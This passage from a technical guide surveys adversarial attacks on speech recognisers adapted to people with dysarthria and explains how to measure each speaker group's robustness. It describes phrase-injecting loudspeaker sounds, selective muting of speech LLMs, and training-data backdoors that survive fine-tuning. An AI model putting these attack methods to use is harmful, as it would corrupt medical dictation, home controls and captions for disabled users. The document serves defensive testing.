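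Dictation gives the attacker the most time. The recording exists as a file before the recogniser processes it, so an attacker with access to the upload can spend hours altering it, knowing exactly what the speaker said. A doctor who dictates because typing is difficult may also find long corrections slow, and may sign the note without making them.

### Altering a finished recording

A per-utterance attack computes a new perturbation for each recording. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) measured a quick version that adjusts the audio once instead of hundreds of times. With full access to the smallest Whisper model, this attack raised the model's WER from 5.6% to 10.3% at an SNR of about 25 dB and to 64.8% at 15 dB. A compressed version of Whisper large-v3 was more robust, with a WER of 6.4% at 19 dB.

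A slower, targeted attack changed single words, turning "call 911" into "call 999" at 31 dB and "open YouTube" into "uninstall YouTube" at 22 dB. In a medical record, changes like these are worse than gibberish, which at least prompts the reader to go back to the recording.

### Disrupting live speech

In a live conversation, an attacker can use a universal attack, a fixed sound designed to work on any utterance, but the sound often has to be loud. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested one on three commercial recognisers that they could not inspect. It made the recognisers get at least half the characters wrong in 60% to 84% of recordings. The SNR was about −7 dB, which means the added sound had more than twice the amplitude of the speech, so the user would hear it.

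The same sound also misled systems that identify the speaker. Each of the six systems that Sun and colleagues tested identified at least 99.9% of the altered recordings as the person the attacker had chosen. These systems had to pick one of 81 enrolled speakers and had no "unknown" option, so the result may overstate the danger to a real voice lock. Still, a speaker check is a weak reason to leave universal attacks out of the threat model.

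A streaming attack uses the beginning of an utterance to disrupt the rest. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, June 2026) presents one called Semantic Gambit. The attacker's software records the first second or more, a language model predicts the next words, and another network uses the recording and the prediction to produce a three-second perturbation. At an SNR of 20 dB, this raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from 2.05% to 35.63%. White noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

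The 35.63% assumes that the computation takes no time. In fact it takes about 0.6 seconds. Xie and colleagues also measured the attack with delays, and compared it with a version that used only the sound and with a fixed universal perturbation. These are the error rates after one second of listening:

| Delay | Semantic Gambit | Sound only | Fixed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.6% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
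| 0.5 seconds | 16.3% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| 1 second | 18.9% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

Most of the advantage disappears with a realistic delay. Some of it returns after two seconds of listening, when Semantic Gambit reached 20.3% with a half-second delay, compared with 10.5% for the fixed perturbation. Across all listening times, Semantic Gambit reached between 16% and 21% with a half-second delay, which is a better range to plan for than 36%.

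When someone speaks slowly, the language model has fewer words from which to guess what comes next. At the average rate of the severe group in Stipancic and colleagues' study, a speaker says little more than one word in the first second, and a recogniser may well get that word wrong. This probably protects the speaker very little, because the guess doesn't have to be right. When Xie and colleagues replaced the guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words, the attack usually became weaker.

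### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

Xie and colleagues added their perturbations digitally. In a home, an attack must still work after passing through a loudspeaker, the room's echoes and a microphone. The strongest evidence that this is possible comes from *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, October 2026). It describes a universal attack sound, about a second long, that comes before the speech and needs no precise timing. For the loudspeaker tests, Liu and colleagues made the sound resemble a phone notification or a car horn.

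When the sound was added digitally, it put a chosen phrase, such as "Unlock the front door", at the start of the transcript in 97.6% of attempts, averaged over 13 models. A second version replaced the whole transcript with a chosen one, such as "Disable the alarm", in 93.4% of attempts on the eight models with text decoders. When played through a loudspeaker to a smaller set of models, the two versions succeeded in 91.5% and 89.5% of attempts, respectively. A third version, designed only to spoil the transcript, produced an average WER of 118%.

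The errors carried over into other software. A voice assistant whose transcript began with "Give me a wrong answer" named Albuquerque as the capital of the United States. A note-taking tool recorded that next week's meeting was cancelled, although nobody in the meeting had said so.

These results need some discounting. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker stood 10 or 20 centimetres from the laptop. In a car at cruising speed, success dropped to between 73% and 83%. Liu and colleagues also had full access to each model when they computed the sound, and left its effect on other models for later work. The effect may be narrow, since Zoom's transcription of the voice assistant test did not contain the inserted phrase. Listeners rated the sounds less natural than real background noise, though they didn't find them clearly artificial.

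The attack also worked on live speech from five native and non-native English speakers. The attacker played the sound as the person began to speak or during a pause. Speech with many long pauses would presumably give an attacker more opportunities, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Another recent attempt was much less successful. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) describes altering a recording so that it would produce a chosen transcript when played aloud. The best version took 11.5 hours to compute, produced the exact transcript in four of ten playbacks, and was still audible as noise. Builders still can't rule out loudspeaker attacks, even though they are unreliable.

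### Silencing one group

A text decoder ends each transcript with an invisible marker, and a muting attack makes it produce that marker first. A recogniser that uses only CTC has no such marker, so it avoids this risk. Attackers can still insert phrases into its transcripts, which Liu and colleagues did at least 94% of the time on each of five CTC models.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests muting on two models that combine a speech encoder with a large language model. A fixed 3.2-second sound, placed before the speech, muted Qwen2-Audio on at least 99.9% of utterances. It muted Granite-Speech on 98.5% when the model took the most likely word at each step, but on only 46% when the model compared several candidate transcripts. An ordinary decoding setting can therefore change the risk considerably.

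Ma and colleagues then made the attack selective. On Qwen2-Audio, a sound meant to mute only women muted 92.2% of women's utterances and 14.7% of men's. A second sound, meant to mute only men, muted 71.2% of men's utterances and raised the WER for women only from 4.5% to 6.6%. Another sound, meant to mute English but not Chinese, muted 85.4% of the English utterances and none of the Chinese ones.

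The selection seems to rely on a distinction the model already makes. Qwen2-Audio can identify a speaker's gender with 92.7% accuracy when asked. In the attack on women, it transcribed more of a speaker's speech when it assigned a higher probability to that speaker being male.

A speech disorder might serve as a trigger in the same way, but Ma and colleagues tested only gender and language, so this appears to be an open question. Severe dysarthria is a plausible trigger because recognisers process it very differently from typical speech. Mild dysarthria would be much less reliable. Disordered voices also differ so much from one another that a trigger based on a single sound might work for only some of them.

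A convincing test would also need dysarthric and healthy speakers recorded under the same conditions. Schu and colleagues could tell the two groups apart in UASpeech and TORGO by the background noise alone. A selective attack developed on those datasets might therefore depend on the background noise and have no effect on the same speakers recorded elsewhere.

Selective muting is mainly a threat to shared services. A personal recogniser has only one user, so an attack cannot single out one speaker among several. In a captioned meeting, an attack could blank one participant's captions and leave everyone else's intact. The other participants might well attribute the missing captions to that person's speech disorder, because recognisers sometimes return nothing for severely disordered speech even without an attack.

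### Poisoning the adaptation data

Adapting a model gives an attacker another way to attack it. In poisoning, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the finished model follows a hidden rule. The model works normally until the input contains a particular sound, called the trigger.

*GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz et al., 2026) used faint bursts of noise, about 0.4 seconds long, as triggers. When a burst coincided with a spoken word, the poisoned recogniser replaced that word with one the attacker chose, such as "allowed" instead of "denied". This worked 89.3% of the time on average across four models and two languages. Earlier attacks planted the same sentence repeatedly, so a simple search for repeated transcripts exposes them, but changing one word at a time leaves no such pattern.

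After further training on clean speech, the trigger still worked 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. So if someone downloads a poisoned model already adapted to dysarthric speech, training it on an hour or two of the user's own recordings would probably not remove the hidden rule.

Large collections accept recordings from many strangers, and *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) points out that anyone who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset can submit malicious ones. The Speech Accessibility Project also has people record themselves at home, although there is no sign that anyone has abused this. Attackers can also target adaptation. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) poisons the data used to fine-tune models such as Whisper, so that a trigger sound adds a whole phrase to the transcript.

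A personal dataset is easier to protect. Condado's was small enough for a person to check every transcript against its recording. An app that keeps learning from corrections needs more care, and should at least store who made each correction.

*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a change in speech rhythm as the trigger instead of an added noise. Dysarthria and stuttering also change rhythm, so a poisoned model could fail only for people with a speech disorder, or a speaker could set off a rhythm trigger by accident. Both possibilities are speculative, but running disordered speech through a model with a known rhythm trigger could test them fairly easily.

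### Private weights, public base

A personal recogniser has the apparent advantage that its weights exist only on the user's device or in a private account, which rules out a direct white-box attack. Black-box attacks are much less effective. When Aravindhan G and colleagues attacked Whisper this way, they needed an SNR of 1.5 to 4 dB to reach a WER of 50%, which means the noise had more than 60% of the amplitude of the speech.

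But the personal model usually starts as a copy of a public one, which an attacker can study. Newer recognisers have proved more vulnerable than older ones to attacks developed on a different model. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) found that targeted attacks transferred between wav2vec 2.0 recognisers at an average SNR of 30 dB. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) recounts that targeted attacks on the older DeepSpeech2 failed to transfer even between two copies that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

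Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues made the most direct measurement in *TransferBreaker* (2026). They adapted four public models, including two versions of Whisper, to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of speech for each language. They then computed perturbations on the public originals and applied them to the adapted copies, which the simulated attacker never saw or queried. The SNR was at least 27 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was at most about 1/22 that of the speech.

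| Base model | WER of the adapted copy | WER under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6% | 93.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 18.3% | 100.4% |
| MMS-1B | 15.9% | 93.1% |
| average | 16.4% | 92.6% |

Adaptation weakened the attack somewhat. The same perturbations produced an average WER of about 136% on the original models, compared with 93% after adaptation, but a transcript with either error rate is useless to the user. Training on 1,000 hours of Polish instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

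Whether a perturbation made for one model works on another seems to depend heavily on whether both were built from the same base model. Xie and colleagues' perturbations for wav2vec 2.0 had almost no effect on Whisper-small, which has a different design and different training. An attacker therefore has to guess the base model, but there are only a few popular ones to try.

These experiments adapted models to a language, using many speakers. Nobody appears to have measured transfer to a model adapted to one person with disordered speech. Transfer might fail there, because personal adaptation can change a model's behaviour drastically, and WER fell far more for Huber and colleagues' speaker than in any of the language experiments. But 1,000 hours of training barely weakened transfer, so an hour or two seems unlikely to stop it, especially with LoRA, which changes the model less than full fine-tuning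 does. Until someone measures it, a builder should assume that attacks that work on the base model will also work on the personal copy.

The transfer result is also limited in scope. The attack was untargeted, so it shows that an outsider can ruin a transcript, which is easier than making a private model write "unlock the door". Each perturbation was computed for a particular recording. The loudspeaker attack in *GhostPrefix* needs no recording, but Liu and colleagues computed it with full access to the model they attacked. It remains unknown whether a sound computed on public Whisper would work through a loudspeaker on someone's personally adapted Whisper.

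### What to test first

For home and wheelchair control, the most useful thing to measure is how much protection the adapted model's private weights provide. The builder can play a universal adversarial sound before the user's commands, first one computed on the adapted model and then one computed on its public base model, and compare the results. Missed and false commands need separate counts because a backup switch may solve the problem of missed commands, while a spoken or on-screen confirmation may solve that of false ones.

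Medical dictation comes closest to the conditions of the transfer experiments, because the recording is finished and an attacker can guess the base model. Planning should start with per-utterance attacks computed on the base model, followed by targeted changes to single words such as drug names and negations. Restricting who can alter a recording between the microphone and the recogniser may help more than any change to the model.

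For captions, muting and inserted phrases are the priority, and the test should include several speakers in one session. Counting blank captions for each speaker would expose an attack on only some speakers, which an average over the whole meeting would hide.

Streaming attacks are a low priority in all three cases. They require software that listens to the user and responds within a second, and at realistic delays they did only somewhat more damage than a fixed sound. Poisoning is also less urgent for a personal model whose recordings come from the user and whose base model comes directly from its original developer. It becomes more urgent if the builder starts from a model adapted by a stranger or trains on recordings that nobody has checked.

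## Measuring robustness separately for each group

Once the builder has chosen the attacks, the next step is to find out which users they would harm most. An average over all users can hide this, because a few badly affected speakers barely change it. The robustness gap is the difference between speaker groups in how much an attack of equal strength harms recognition. It is separate from the accuracy gap that exists before any attack, although researchers often use the same word for both. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, reports that early work largely treated unequal error rates on ordinary speech as "robustness failures".

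### The test in order

Each group should be tested on the same speech material, recorded with the same type of microphone. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech*, de Groot, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran an unadapted Whisper on TORGO. Its CER on single words was 85.6% for dysarthric speakers and 18.2% for healthy speakers, and on sentences it was 22.7% and 1.3%. The gap between the groups is 67 percentage points on words and 21 on sentences, but comparing dysarthric speakers' words with healthy speakers' sentences would give a gap of 84 points. TORGO also contains two versions of its recordings, one from a head-mounted microphone and a lower-quality one from a microphone array, and a comparison should use the same version for all speakers.

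A mismatch between groups can produce a false finding even when its effect on errors is small. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) simulated two groups with identical true error rates, plus a nuisance factor that raised errors by about 11%. When the factor affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's, the usual comparison showed a significant difference 83% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Including the factor in the statistical model reduced false positives to 5%. This only works for documented factors, so the test data should list the microphone, room and prompt for every recording.

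The next step is to separate speakers by severity and by condition where there are enough of them, but often there are too few. When Wang and colleagues grouped TORGO's speakers for their work on synthetic speech, the "moderate" and "moderate-severe" groups had one person each. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) report in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* that even the first challenge's final test set, with 50 speakers, had too few with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for a separate analysis. It is better to list one or two speakers individually than to call them a group.

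The next step is to measure the clean error on exactly the recordings that the attack will alter. The SAP challenge scores against two reference transcripts to account for disfluencies, and for about 15% of the baseline Whisper transcripts, one reference gave a lower WER than the other. If the scorer can switch references after the attack, part of the change in WER will come from the scoring, so each recording should keep the reference that gave the lower clean error.

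The attacks should cover several strengths, for example SNRs of 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 dB, which also helps to catch a badly run attack. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, a larger allowed change should always do more damage, and an attack with no limit should always succeed. If doubling the number of search steps makes a further difference, the search stopped too early. These checks should be run separately for each group, because a search that stops too early on long recordings would make slow speakers look robust. At the speaking rates that Stipancic and colleagues measured, a severely affected speaker takes about 2.4 times as long over a sentence as a typical speaker, which gives the attacker about 2.4 times as many numbers to adjust. Where the builder runs several attacks, the checklist recommends keeping the worst result for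 each recording.

Random noise with the same energy as the attack serves as a control. Without it, a builder can't tell whether a group is vulnerable to attacks in particular or to noise in general. These vulnerabilities can differ greatly. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared Whisper-small with a SpeechBrain model of similar size. With white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper had a WER of 52% and the other model 89%. Under an attack at 35 dB, both had a WER of about 75%. To compare speakers, a builder should use noise and an attack with the same SNR, then subtract the error caused by the noise from the error caused by the attack to find the attack's extra harm.

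The results should show each speaker's error on clean and attacked audio, and group averages should give each speaker equal weight. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) criticises the common practice of averaging over all recordings, which lets the people who recorded most dominate the result. If the recogniser includes a defence that can refuse audio, the results should also show each speaker's rate of false rejection.

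### What counts as equal strength

A fixed perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is harsher on quiet speakers, and also on short recordings, because both have less total energy. Olivier and Raj avoid this by choosing the SNR first and computing a separate limit for each recording $x$:

$$\varepsilon_x = \frac{\|x\|_2}{10^{\text{SNR}/20}}$$

Using the same SNR for every speaker is the right way to test whether a recogniser handles one kind of speech worse than another. It doesn't predict what happens in a room, where a loudspeaker plays at the same volume whoever is talking, so a person with a weak voice faces a lower SNR. A home-control test should therefore also compare groups with the attack at a fixed loudness.

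Setting the SNR for each recording leaves another problem, because $x$ includes the background noise. A noisy recording has more energy, so it gets a larger perturbation. The effect could be substantial in the standard datasets. Schu and colleagues estimated that speech in UASpeech was on average 3.7 dB above the background for healthy speakers, but 7.6 dB below it for dysarthric ones. If the ratio of speech to background is $b$ decibels, the perturbation is closer to the speech than the nominal SNR suggests, by

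$$10 \log_{10}\left(1 + 10^{-b/10}\right) \text{ dB}$$

With these averages, an attack at a nominal 30 dB is 28.5 dB below the healthy speech but only 21.7 dB below the dysarthric speech, so its amplitude relative to the speech is more than twice as large for the dysarthric group. For TORGO, the same calculation gives 27.9 and 24.5 dB, respectively. These figures are rough because the noise varied greatly between recordings, but readers could easily mistake a difference of 7 dB for a robustness gap. The builder can reduce this difference by estimating the energy of the speech alone when setting the limit.

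An average SNR also understates how large a perturbation is relative to quiet sounds, because loud vowels contribute most of the energy in a recording. Suppose the overall SNR is 30 dB and the perturbation is equally strong throughout. A consonant 20 dB quieter than the average then has a local SNR of only 10 dB. The perturbation's amplitude is about 3% of the average speech amplitude, but nearly a third of the consonant's. An attack can be even more effective if it concentrates its energy on the sounds that matter for recognition.

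This may put dysarthric speakers at a disadvantage because, as de Groot and colleagues note, their speech often contains low-energy sounds. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects attacks. Researchers could test it by running the attack twice, once with a limit on the overall SNR and once with a limit for each 25-millisecond window. If a gap between the groups shrinks under the second limit, quiet sounds explain at least part of the gap.

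Published attack strengths need a similar check, because some researchers compare peak levels instead of energies. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) describes a universal attack whose loudest point was about 32 dB below that of the speech. Speech has brief peaks and long quiet stretches, while a perturbation can stay near its maximum throughout. If it does, and the speech has an RMS amplitude one tenth of its peak, a 32 dB difference in peak level is only a 12 dB difference in energy.

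### A test on seven accents

*ACES* (Parekh, 2026) carried out much of this test on accented speech, to find out whether an attacker could exploit a recogniser's internal information about accent. The recogniser was wav2vec 2.0 base, a CTC model trained on English audiobooks. The recordings were 100 utterances from each of seven accent groups in Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers.

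To find that information, Parekh first averaged the model's internal vectors over each utterance, giving 768 numbers per utterance, and trained a simple classifier to predict the accent from them. Eight directions in the third layer were enough to predict it with 96.3% accuracy. But these directions were not very stable. When Parekh learned them separately from two random halves of the data, the two sets were about 50 degrees apart, where 0 would mean identical and 90 unrelated.

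The second step was an attack by projected gradient descent, with 80 steps and the same limit for every recording, equivalent to about 60 dB for a typical five-second utterance. With $h$ for the model's internal vector and $P$ for the projection onto the eight accent directions, the attack maximised

$$L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta) + \beta \, \big\| P\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big) \big\|^2$$

The first term rewards wrong transcripts, and the second rewards moving the vector along the accent directions. Parekh compared this attack with one that used eight random directions and with an unconstrained attack, which drops the second term. The table shows the resulting WER, with the groups ordered by their error before the attack.

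| Accent group | No attack | Random directions | Accent directions | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 19.4% | 23.2% | 24.5% | 28.4% |
| African | 27.1% | 34.3% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| Bermuda | 30.9% | 42.6% | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| Singapore | 31.9% | 40.8% | 42.2% | 43.6% |
| Wales | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.8% | 52.9% |
| Malaysia | 39.8% | 51.1% | 52.6% | 58.1% |
| Indian | 40.7% | 54.1% | 56.3% | 56.7% |
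| Highest minus lowest | 21.3 points | 30.9 points | 31.8 points | 29.7 points |

The accent attack widened the gap between the best and worst group from 21.3 to 31.8 points, an increase of nearly 50% that Parekh emphasises, but most of that widening happened under every attack. The gap was only 0.9 points wider than with random directions. The accent attack also did less damage than the unconstrained attack in all seven groups, so an attacker who wanted to harm speakers with other accents would do better with the unconstrained attack. The gap was widest under the accent attack because it spared US speakers, whose WER rose to 24.5% instead of 28.4%.

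There is some evidence that the accent directions matter. They did more damage than random directions in six of the seven groups, by 1.3 points on average. Parekh also shuffled the accent labels, learned eight new directions from them and repeated the attack. The advantage over random directions disappeared, averaging −0.5 points. At five times the perturbation size, the accent attack's gap was 4.8 points wider than the random-direction attack's.

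These differences are still small compared with the uncertainty. Processing utterances one by one instead of in batches changed the accent attack's gap from 31.8 to 28.4 points, which is more than the difference between using accent and random directions. Parekh gives no confidence intervals or speaker counts for the groups, and acknowledges that accents may be correlated with recording conditions. The fixed limit makes this problem worse, because a group with quieter recordings was tested at a lower SNR. Parekh also didn't test plain random noise. The "random" attack still searches for wrong transcripts, so it controls for the choice of directions but not for noise.

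Parekh finally tried to reduce the gap by removing accent information, subtracting half of each internal vector's component along the accent directions while the recogniser was running. On clean audio, the average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0% and the gap from 21.3 to 21.7 points. The Welsh group's WER rose most, by 0.7 points, while the US group's fell by 0.1. Under attack, the average WER rose from 39.0% to 39.2%, but the gap fell from 28.4 to 27.9 points.

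Parekh proposes that the directions that distinguish accents also help to distinguish speech sounds, so removing them blurs both. This is plausible, and if it is right, deleting "dysarthria information" in the same way would be risky, since dysarthria changes the speech sounds themselves. But the experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because with 100 sentences of perhaps ten words each, 0.7 points is about seven words. It is safer to conclude that removing half of the accent information in one layer had almost no effect.

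### Five measures that can disagree

If a group's WER is $W_0$ before the attack and $W_a$ under attack, the absolute increase is $W_a - W_0$, in percentage points. Shah and colleagues also report this measure in *Speech Robust Bench*. The relative increase is $(W_a - W_0)/W_0$. A third measure is the share of previously correct words that the recogniser gets wrong under attack. An exact count requires aligning both transcripts with the reference, but $(W_a - W_0)/(1 - W_0)$ is a rough substitute if there are few insertions.

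Under Parekh's unconstrained attack, these measures disagree about which of two groups suffered more.

| | US | Indian |
|---|---|---|
| WER before the attack | 19.4% | 40.7% |
| WER under attack | 28.4% | 56.7% |
| Absolute increase | 9.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Relative increase | 46% | 39% |
| Correct words lost (approximate) | 11% | 27% |

The Indian group's WER rose far more in absolute terms but less in relative terms, because it was already high before the attack. An attack that doubled every speaker's WER would add 5 points for a speaker at 5% and 40 points for a speaker at 40%, though the relative increase would be the same. Under Parekh's accent attack, the Indian group's WER rose more by both measures, with an increase of 15.6 points against 5.1, or 38% against 26% relative to clean WER.

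The share of correct words lost is probably the most useful of the three figures for a person who depends on a recogniser, because it measures how much usable recognition the attack takes away. It becomes unreliable when there are few correct words to lose, so the clean and attacked WER should always appear next to it. The relative increase in WER is the easiest figure to misuse when reported alone, because it makes a recogniser look robust for the people it already serves worst.

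Comparisons of several groups also need a reference group. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) distinguishes measures that compare each group with the lowest-error group from those that compare it with a chosen norm group. The lowest-error group can change from one attack to the next, which would make the gaps hard to compare across attacks. For disordered speech, healthy speakers recorded with the same equipment are the natural norm group.

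The attack success rate is the share of recordings on which the attack reaches its goal. A targeted attack has a clear goal, such as making the transcript contain "unlock the door". For an untargeted attack the researcher has to define success, and the common definitions work poorly for disordered speech. Neekhara and colleagues counted a success when the attack changed more than half of the characters in the model's own clean transcript, whether or not that transcript was right. For a severely affected speaker, an attack could therefore count as a success by turning one wrong sentence into another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which deals with classifiers, counts only inputs that the model got right before the attack. Under that rule, if a recogniser gets 40% of someone's words right and its errors are independent, only about 1% of that person's five-word sentences will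 qualify. Counting success by command or by word avoids both problems.

All these measures describe one attack strength. Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023), in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, combine several by plotting a group's accuracy against attack strength and taking the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC}_g = \int_{\varepsilon_{\min}}^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{accuracy}_g(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

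They then report the largest difference in area between any two groups. A larger area means that recognition holds up better, but the area also depends on accuracy before the attack. Suppose speaker A has a clean accuracy of 90%, which falls to 85%, 70% and 30% at 40, 30 and 20 dB. Speaker B starts at 50% and falls to 48%, 42% and 25%. Joining the points with straight lines gives an average accuracy between 20 and 40 dB of 64% for A and 39% for B, so A seems more robust. Dividing each average by the speaker's clean accuracy gives 71% for A and 79% for B, so B keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy. A report should give both the average accuracy and the share of clean accuracy kept.

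The result also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Richards and colleagues tested perturbation sizes from 0.0001 to 0.3. On the linear scale in their formula, two thirds of the area lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the strongest attacks dominate the result. On a decibel scale, more than half of the range lies below 0.01. A decibel scale is therefore better for anyone mainly worried about attacks that listeners won't notice.

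Like WER, the five measures don't capture differences in meaning. Zheng and colleagues give the example of two systems transcribing "how do you spell exercise". One returned "how do you feel exercise", with a WER of 20%, and the other returned "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40%. The first got 42% and the second 90% on a score designed to match human judgements of meaning. Attacks that replace a drug name or remove a "not" need to be counted separately, because they hardly change the WER.

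### Errors above 100% and ceilings

De Groot and colleagues found a CER of 165% for unadapted Whisper on the dysarthric speech in UASpeech, which means that the model added large amounts of text. If an attack made the model return nothing, the CER would fall to 100%, which would look like a 65-point improvement even though the attack had removed every correct word.

Capping the error of each recording at 100%, as Zheng and colleagues do, prevents this but creates a ceiling. Alsayegh and Masood report that earlier studies often found error rates above 60% for severe dysarthria. With a cap, a speaker's error rate can rise by at most 40 points if it starts at 60%, but by 95 if it starts at 5%. A strong enough attack will therefore raise error rates more for typical speakers, simply because they started lower. At the extreme, everyone ends up near 100% and the groups look equal under attack.

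At 40 dB, Olivier and Raj's attack already raised the WER of the smallest multilingual Whisper model from 5.8% to 96%, close to the ceiling. A test of that model that started at 40 dB would therefore be almost useless for comparing speakers. The range should start with attacks weak enough that, even for the worst-recognised speaker, the model still gets most of the words it recognised correctly without an attack.

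Another way to avoid the ceiling is to search for the weakest perturbation that achieves a fixed goal on each recording. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* describes a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible perturbation sizes. For a voice-controlled light, this could measure the highest SNR at which an attack makes "lights off" fail, for each speaker whose command worked before the attack. Counting deleted and inserted words separately is useful here too, because it distinguishes attacks that remove a speaker's words from attacks that add words the speaker didn't say.

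### Few speakers, many recordings

UASpeech has 15 dysarthric speakers with, in Schu and colleagues' count, 721 recordings each, or 10,815 in all. It is tempting to treat these as thousands of independent observations, which makes almost any difference between groups statistically significant. But recordings of one person resemble each other, and a new recording of the same person says little about the next person. The usual correction for $n$ recordings in groups of $m$, with a correlation $\rho$ within each group, is

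$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.4, the 10,815 recordings are worth about 37 independent ones.

Liu, Veliche and Peng show how easily treating utterances as independent leads to wrong conclusions. They tested a recogniser on the two standard test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. When they treated the utterances as independent, men had a significantly lower WER than women on one set (a ratio of 0.86) and a significantly higher one on the other (1.34). They then used a model that allows each speaker to be easier or harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to gender. The ratios hardly changed, but the confidence intervals became much wider (0.67 to 1.14 on the first set and 0.93 to 1.76 on the second), so neither difference was significant any more.

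A simpler remedy is to resample by speaker. An ordinary bootstrap draws recordings at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result for each of thousands of draws. The spread of these results gives a confidence interval. A blockwise bootstrap draws whole speakers, with all their recordings. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared the two methods on simulated data with 100 blocks of 30 strongly correlated utterances. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for the blockwise bootstrap. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) also applies the blockwise method to relative differences. In an attack test, each draw should include a speaker's clean and attacked results together, so that the interval is for the change between them.

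Resampling can't make up for having very few speakers. Liu and Peng's mathematical guarantee requires many blocks, and TORGO has only eight dysarthric speakers. Suppose a builder compares the four severe speakers with the other four. There are only 70 ways to choose four speakers from eight, so even if every severe speaker loses more than every milder one, a two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 2/70, or 2.9%. If a single pair is out of order, the p-value rises to 5.7%, above the conventional 5% threshold.

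Group results are even less reliable for disordered speech because its speakers differ so much. In Zheng and colleagues' test set, the unadapted Whisper's WER for speakers with Parkinson's disease averaged 18.5%, with a standard deviation between speakers of 19.3 points. One or two people can determine the result for such a group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* treats outlier speakers as a possible source of bias in group results. That makes sense when the outlier has a broken microphone, but with disordered speech the outlier may be the person who most needs the recogniser. Reporting the result both with and without such speakers is safer than excluding them.

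Resampling by speaker is impossible for a recogniser adapted to one person, and it is unnecessary because the results only need to apply to that person. The recordings should come from several days, and the bootstrap should resample whole days, because fatigue affects everything a person says in one session.

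## Is disordered speech easier to attack?

Nobody appears to have published a test that answers this question, which would require attacking the transcription of disordered and typical speech at equal strength and comparing the damage. Richards and colleagues describe their 2023 work as the first on unequal adversarial robustness in speech, but they compared accents, ages and genders. Researchers have also attacked systems that detect Parkinson's disease from the voice, but those systems don't transcribe speech.

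The remaining evidence is theory and tests on other kinds of speech. Based on this evidence, an unadapted recogniser is somewhat more likely than not to be more fragile on disordered speech, meaning that an attack makes it get wrong a larger share of the words it had recognised correctly. For a recogniser adapted to its user, the evidence gives little basis for a guess in either direction.

### How much perturbation a word can take

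A recogniser scores the candidate words and, in the simplest case, picks the one with the highest score. Let $m$ be the correct word's lead over the runner-up. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ can shrink this lead by at most $L$ per unit of its size. Then

$$m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - L\,\|\delta\|$$

and the correct word stays ahead as long as $\|\delta\| < m/L$.

Suppose a typical speaker and a dysarthric speaker each say "stop" to the same recogniser, with $L = 100$. The typical speaker's word has a lead of 4, and the dysarthric speaker's has a lead of 0.8. With only two candidates and the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, these leads correspond to 98% and 69% confidence. The typical speaker's word is safe from any perturbation smaller than 0.04, and the dysarthric speaker's from any smaller than 0.008. If both recordings have a total size $\|x\|$ of 10, these limits correspond to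 SNRs of 48 and 62 dB.

This is the main theoretical reason to expect greater fragility. Blurred sounds make the recogniser less certain, and a small lead takes less to overturn. The training loss $\ell$ points the same way. For a small perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, Nafez and colleagues approximate the worst loss an attacker can cause as the loss before the attack plus $\varepsilon$ times the steepness of the loss. With two candidates,

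$$\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \|\nabla \ell\| = \frac{\|\nabla m\|}{1 + e^{m}}$$

If the lead changes at the same rate for both speakers, the loss rises about 17 times faster at a lead of 0.8 than at a lead of 4.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that $L$ is the same for both speakers. Adaptation changes the model, so it can change $L$ as well as the lead. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

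| | Lead $m$ | $L$ | Safe up to at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical speaker, general model | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| dysarthric speaker, general model | 0.8 | 100 | 0.008 |
| dysarthric speaker, adapted model A | 2.4 | 40 | 0.06 |
| dysarthric speaker, adapted model B | 2.4 | 400 | 0.006 |

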